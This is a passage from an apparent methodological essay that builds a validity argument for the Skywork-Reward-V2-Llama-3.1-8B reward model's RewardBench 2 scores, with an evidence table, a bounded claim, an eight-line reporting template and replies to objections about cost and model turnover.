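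Reynolds accepts that the line between the two kinds of failure depends on how detailed the records are. If both studies had recorded subtle and obvious errors separately, comparing the records would have revealed the mismatch. The distinction is still useful in practice because almost anyone can compare two records, while spotting the second kind of failure takes someone who knows what might change the relationship.

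### The evidence for the Skywork model

Reynolds gives each inference one of three verdicts and illustrates them with an invented law firm that will tolerate serious errors in at most 3% of reviewed memos. If 1 memo in a sample of 200 has a serious error, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%, so the claim that the rate is at most 3% is supported. With 2 such memos, the upper limit is 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved. With 18, even the lower limit is 5.90%, so the claim is defeated.

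Published evidence on the Skywork model rarely allows such a neat calculation, so the verdicts below involve judgment. An assumption about how this model behaves counts as supported only if someone has tested it on this model. If the only evidence comes from other reward models, the assumption may be plausible but remains unresolved.

| Inference | Assumption | Best published evidence | Reward model tested | Verdict |
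|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Evaluators counted the results correctly | Liu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both report 84.1 | This model | Supported |
| Scoring | Labels are accurate enough to tell good reward models from bad ones | Land and Bikel flagged 10% of items in five domains | None in particular; 114 models helped check the labels | Supported |
| Generalization | There are enough items | Margin of about 2 points on the average | This model | Supported |
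| Generalization | It did not learn the benchmark's labels in training | It matched 78% of wrong labels, mostly on another benchmark; other reward models matched 38% | This model | Unresolved |
| Generalization | Harmless changes of wording leave its confidence alone | Zang and colleagues found losses on chat items after typos or a stray username | This model | Defeated for chat |
| Extrapolation | It judges long reports and agents' actions as well as ordinary answers | 66.7% on DeepResearch RewardBench's sets of four; 65.9% on Plan-RewardBench's pairs | This model | Defeated |
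| Extrapolation | It ranks responses for the right reasons | Searches of one-word answers and studies of internal activity | Earlier Skywork models and others | Unresolved |
| Extrapolation | It selects well in best-of-N | Results improved with N on five tests with checkable answers | This model | Supported for such tests |
| Extrapolation | Training on its scores improves a policy | Ma and colleagues' policy improved in one subject and got worse in two | This model, with a very small policy | Unresolved |
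| Decision | Adopting it is better than the alternatives | Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves | Other reward models | Unresolved until a user names the alternatives |

The conclusion about best-of-N is based mainly on tests by the model's makers. Liu and colleagues used the model to select from increasing numbers of candidates on the five tests used to build PPE's correctness half, and performance kept rising with N on all five. The model also scored 82.3 for helpfulness and 82.8 for harmlessness on RMB's best-of-N items, compared with 63.9 and 68.2 for GPT-4o.

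Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, which supports the same claim but describes reward models as a class. Reynolds calls this relationship convergence, because the two studies bear on the same claim and neither depends on the other's result. The studies are less independent than they look, because both use the MATH and IFEval tests, and Liu and colleagues used PPE as one of the benchmarks for tracking an early version of their model.

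The evidence on training is harder to combine. Liu and colleagues ran their own RLHF experiments and human evaluation and describe their models' downstream performance as strong, whereas Ma and colleagues' results were mixed. Zang and colleagues linked losses of confidence to worse training results, but they measured those results by how often GPT-5 preferred a policy trained under altered conditions to one trained normally with the same reward model. A reward model that produced equally poor policies under both conditions would show no loss on that measure.

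*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies with several models from the current Skywork family. The Llama and Qwen3 versions with 8 billion parameters both had an accuracy of 72.0% in that study, although the Llama version leads by about six points on RewardBench 2. Other experiments in the study used the Llama version's scores as the measure of true quality. Those experiments can't show whether the model's judgments are right, because they assume that they are.

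### The strongest claim the evidence allows

The evidence supports a claim of about this strength:

> On prompts and responses like those in RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B usually ranks the labelled-best response first. Its accuracy ranges from about 66% on following exact instructions to 98% on staying on topic, though it may have learned some of the labels. It can also improve results by choosing among many answers to questions with checkable solutions.

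"84.1% accuracy" averages five accuracy figures and a Ties score, so it isn't the share of any one set of items, though it is shorter and sounds more exact than the longer claim. A reader could also mistake it for the chance that the model is right about any two answers, or take it as a reason to train with the model. The longer claim supports neither reading. It also doesn't cover aligned judgment, because the evidence on the model's reasons is unresolved.

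### A short reporting template

Reynolds's full record has 13 fields. The template below has eight, and its last column is filled in for a company that wants to use the Skywork model to choose among 16 answers in a mathematics tutor.

| Line | Who fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended claim and use | User | Choosing from 16 answers gives students more correct solutions than showing the first one |
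| Label source and error estimate | Benchmark maker | Majority vote of language models, then a hand check; the audit flagged 9% of Math items |
| Coverage | Benchmark maker | 183 Math items, from middle school to college, each with one correct response |
| Uncertainty | Benchmark maker | 77.6%, give or take 6 points on new items |
| Perturbation results | Benchmark maker supplies reworded items; user adds typical student wording | Confidence losses on chat items; the tutor's own wording still to test |
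| Process evidence | Reward model's developer or outside researchers | Studies of earlier Skywork models, which may not apply |
| Results in use | User | Share of 200 student questions answered correctly, with and without selection |
| Known misuse | Both | Choosing a reward model for PPO by its Math score |

The "results in use" line can make much of the chain unnecessary. If the company tests the whole tutor on its own students' questions, it no longer needs to argue from RewardBench 2 to the tutor. Reynolds calls this replacement. The benchmark would still have helped the company decide which reward models to test. But a good result with one reward model wouldn't show that higher benchmark scores go with better results in the tutor.

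Perturbation results should include the change on each item as well as the change in average accuracy. In one experiment that Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to benchmark items changed the average score by a median of 0.7 points across 32 comparisons, while individual items moved by a median of 6.8 points. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out. If a benchmark maker publishes results for each item, users can see such changes and check the kinds of item they care about.

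The misuse line needs to name specific uses. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) does this for an 18-item benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish real instructions from quoted ones. The benchmark is intended for diagnosing problems with items, scoring rules, evaluators and particular models in controlled tests. The paper rules out using it to certify a system for deployment, rank vendors or give a general safety score. For RewardBench 2, the misuse line could rule out using the Safety score as evidence that a reward model can identify when a refusal is needed.

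The reward model's developer also has to contribute, because neither the benchmark maker nor the user can see the training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that, for the older v0.2 model, Skywork removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench. A similar count for the current model would do much to settle whether it learned the benchmark's labels. Reynolds treats a claim that nobody can test as a defect in the argument, so the argument should list this question as unresolved until Skywork releases the data or checks it.

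### Cost, box-ticking and new models

The most practical objection is that this is too much work. Malik and colleagues report that an average reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes to run on RewardBench 2. By comparison, checking 200 student questions with and without selection means grading 400 answers, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. Few small companies could commission a label audit and a study of the model's internal activity as well.

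Users don't have to complete the whole template themselves, since most of it is work that someone does once for everyone. Land and Bikel have already published their list of suspect items, and anyone with item-by-item results can use it to rescore a reward model without running the model again. Users should do more themselves when they make stronger claims. Reynolds suggests that a small organization check a modest sample of past cases, then run the system alongside its normal work before relying on its output. That evidence justifies only a narrow use, but the company may not want more than that. Twenty hours is also a small loss compared with a failed PPO run.

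A more serious worry is that a benchmark maker could fill in all eight lines with favourable evidence and publish something that only looks like a validity argument. Reynolds concedes that a complete record guarantees nothing, and that someone whose claim fails can keep narrowing it until it passes. Choosing among measures after seeing the results has a similar effect, and it probably inflated Frick and colleagues' highest correlation.

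Two habits reduce the risk. The user can write down, before testing, what result would defeat the claim. For the tutor, that might be a gain of less than three percentage points in correct answers. Someone with no stake in the result can then choose the test questions and grade the answers. Neither habit helps if the people involved overlook an important difference between the benchmark and the real setting. No one has shown that keeping such records improves evaluators' decisions. Reynolds's worked example is invented, and Reynolds proposes testing the method by comparing evaluators who use it with others who don't.

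Developers also replace models quickly, so by the time a validity argument is finished, people may no longer want to use the model it covers. A careful argument about Skywork's v0.2 model would have been out of date within a year, and Liu and colleagues released eight reward models in the V2 series at once.

Much of the argument still holds when the reward model is replaced, though. A new reward model doesn't change RewardBench 2's labels or coverage, and evaluators can reuse any reworded items. The score, the perturbation results and the process evidence need new runs, most of which are automatic. If the developer changes the policy and keeps the reward model, evaluators mainly need to repeat the test of results in use. This is manageable for best-of-N but much harder for RLHF, where every new run may start from a different policy. Reynolds accepts that fast turnover will sometimes make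 a use impractical, but argues that evidence about an old version still doesn't apply to a new one by default.

Users can also slow the turnover. A company that downloads the Skywork model can keep the same file for as long as the evidence for it holds. The provider of a commercial judge may change the model without changing its name, so a company that pays for one should regularly run it on a fixed set of graded answers.
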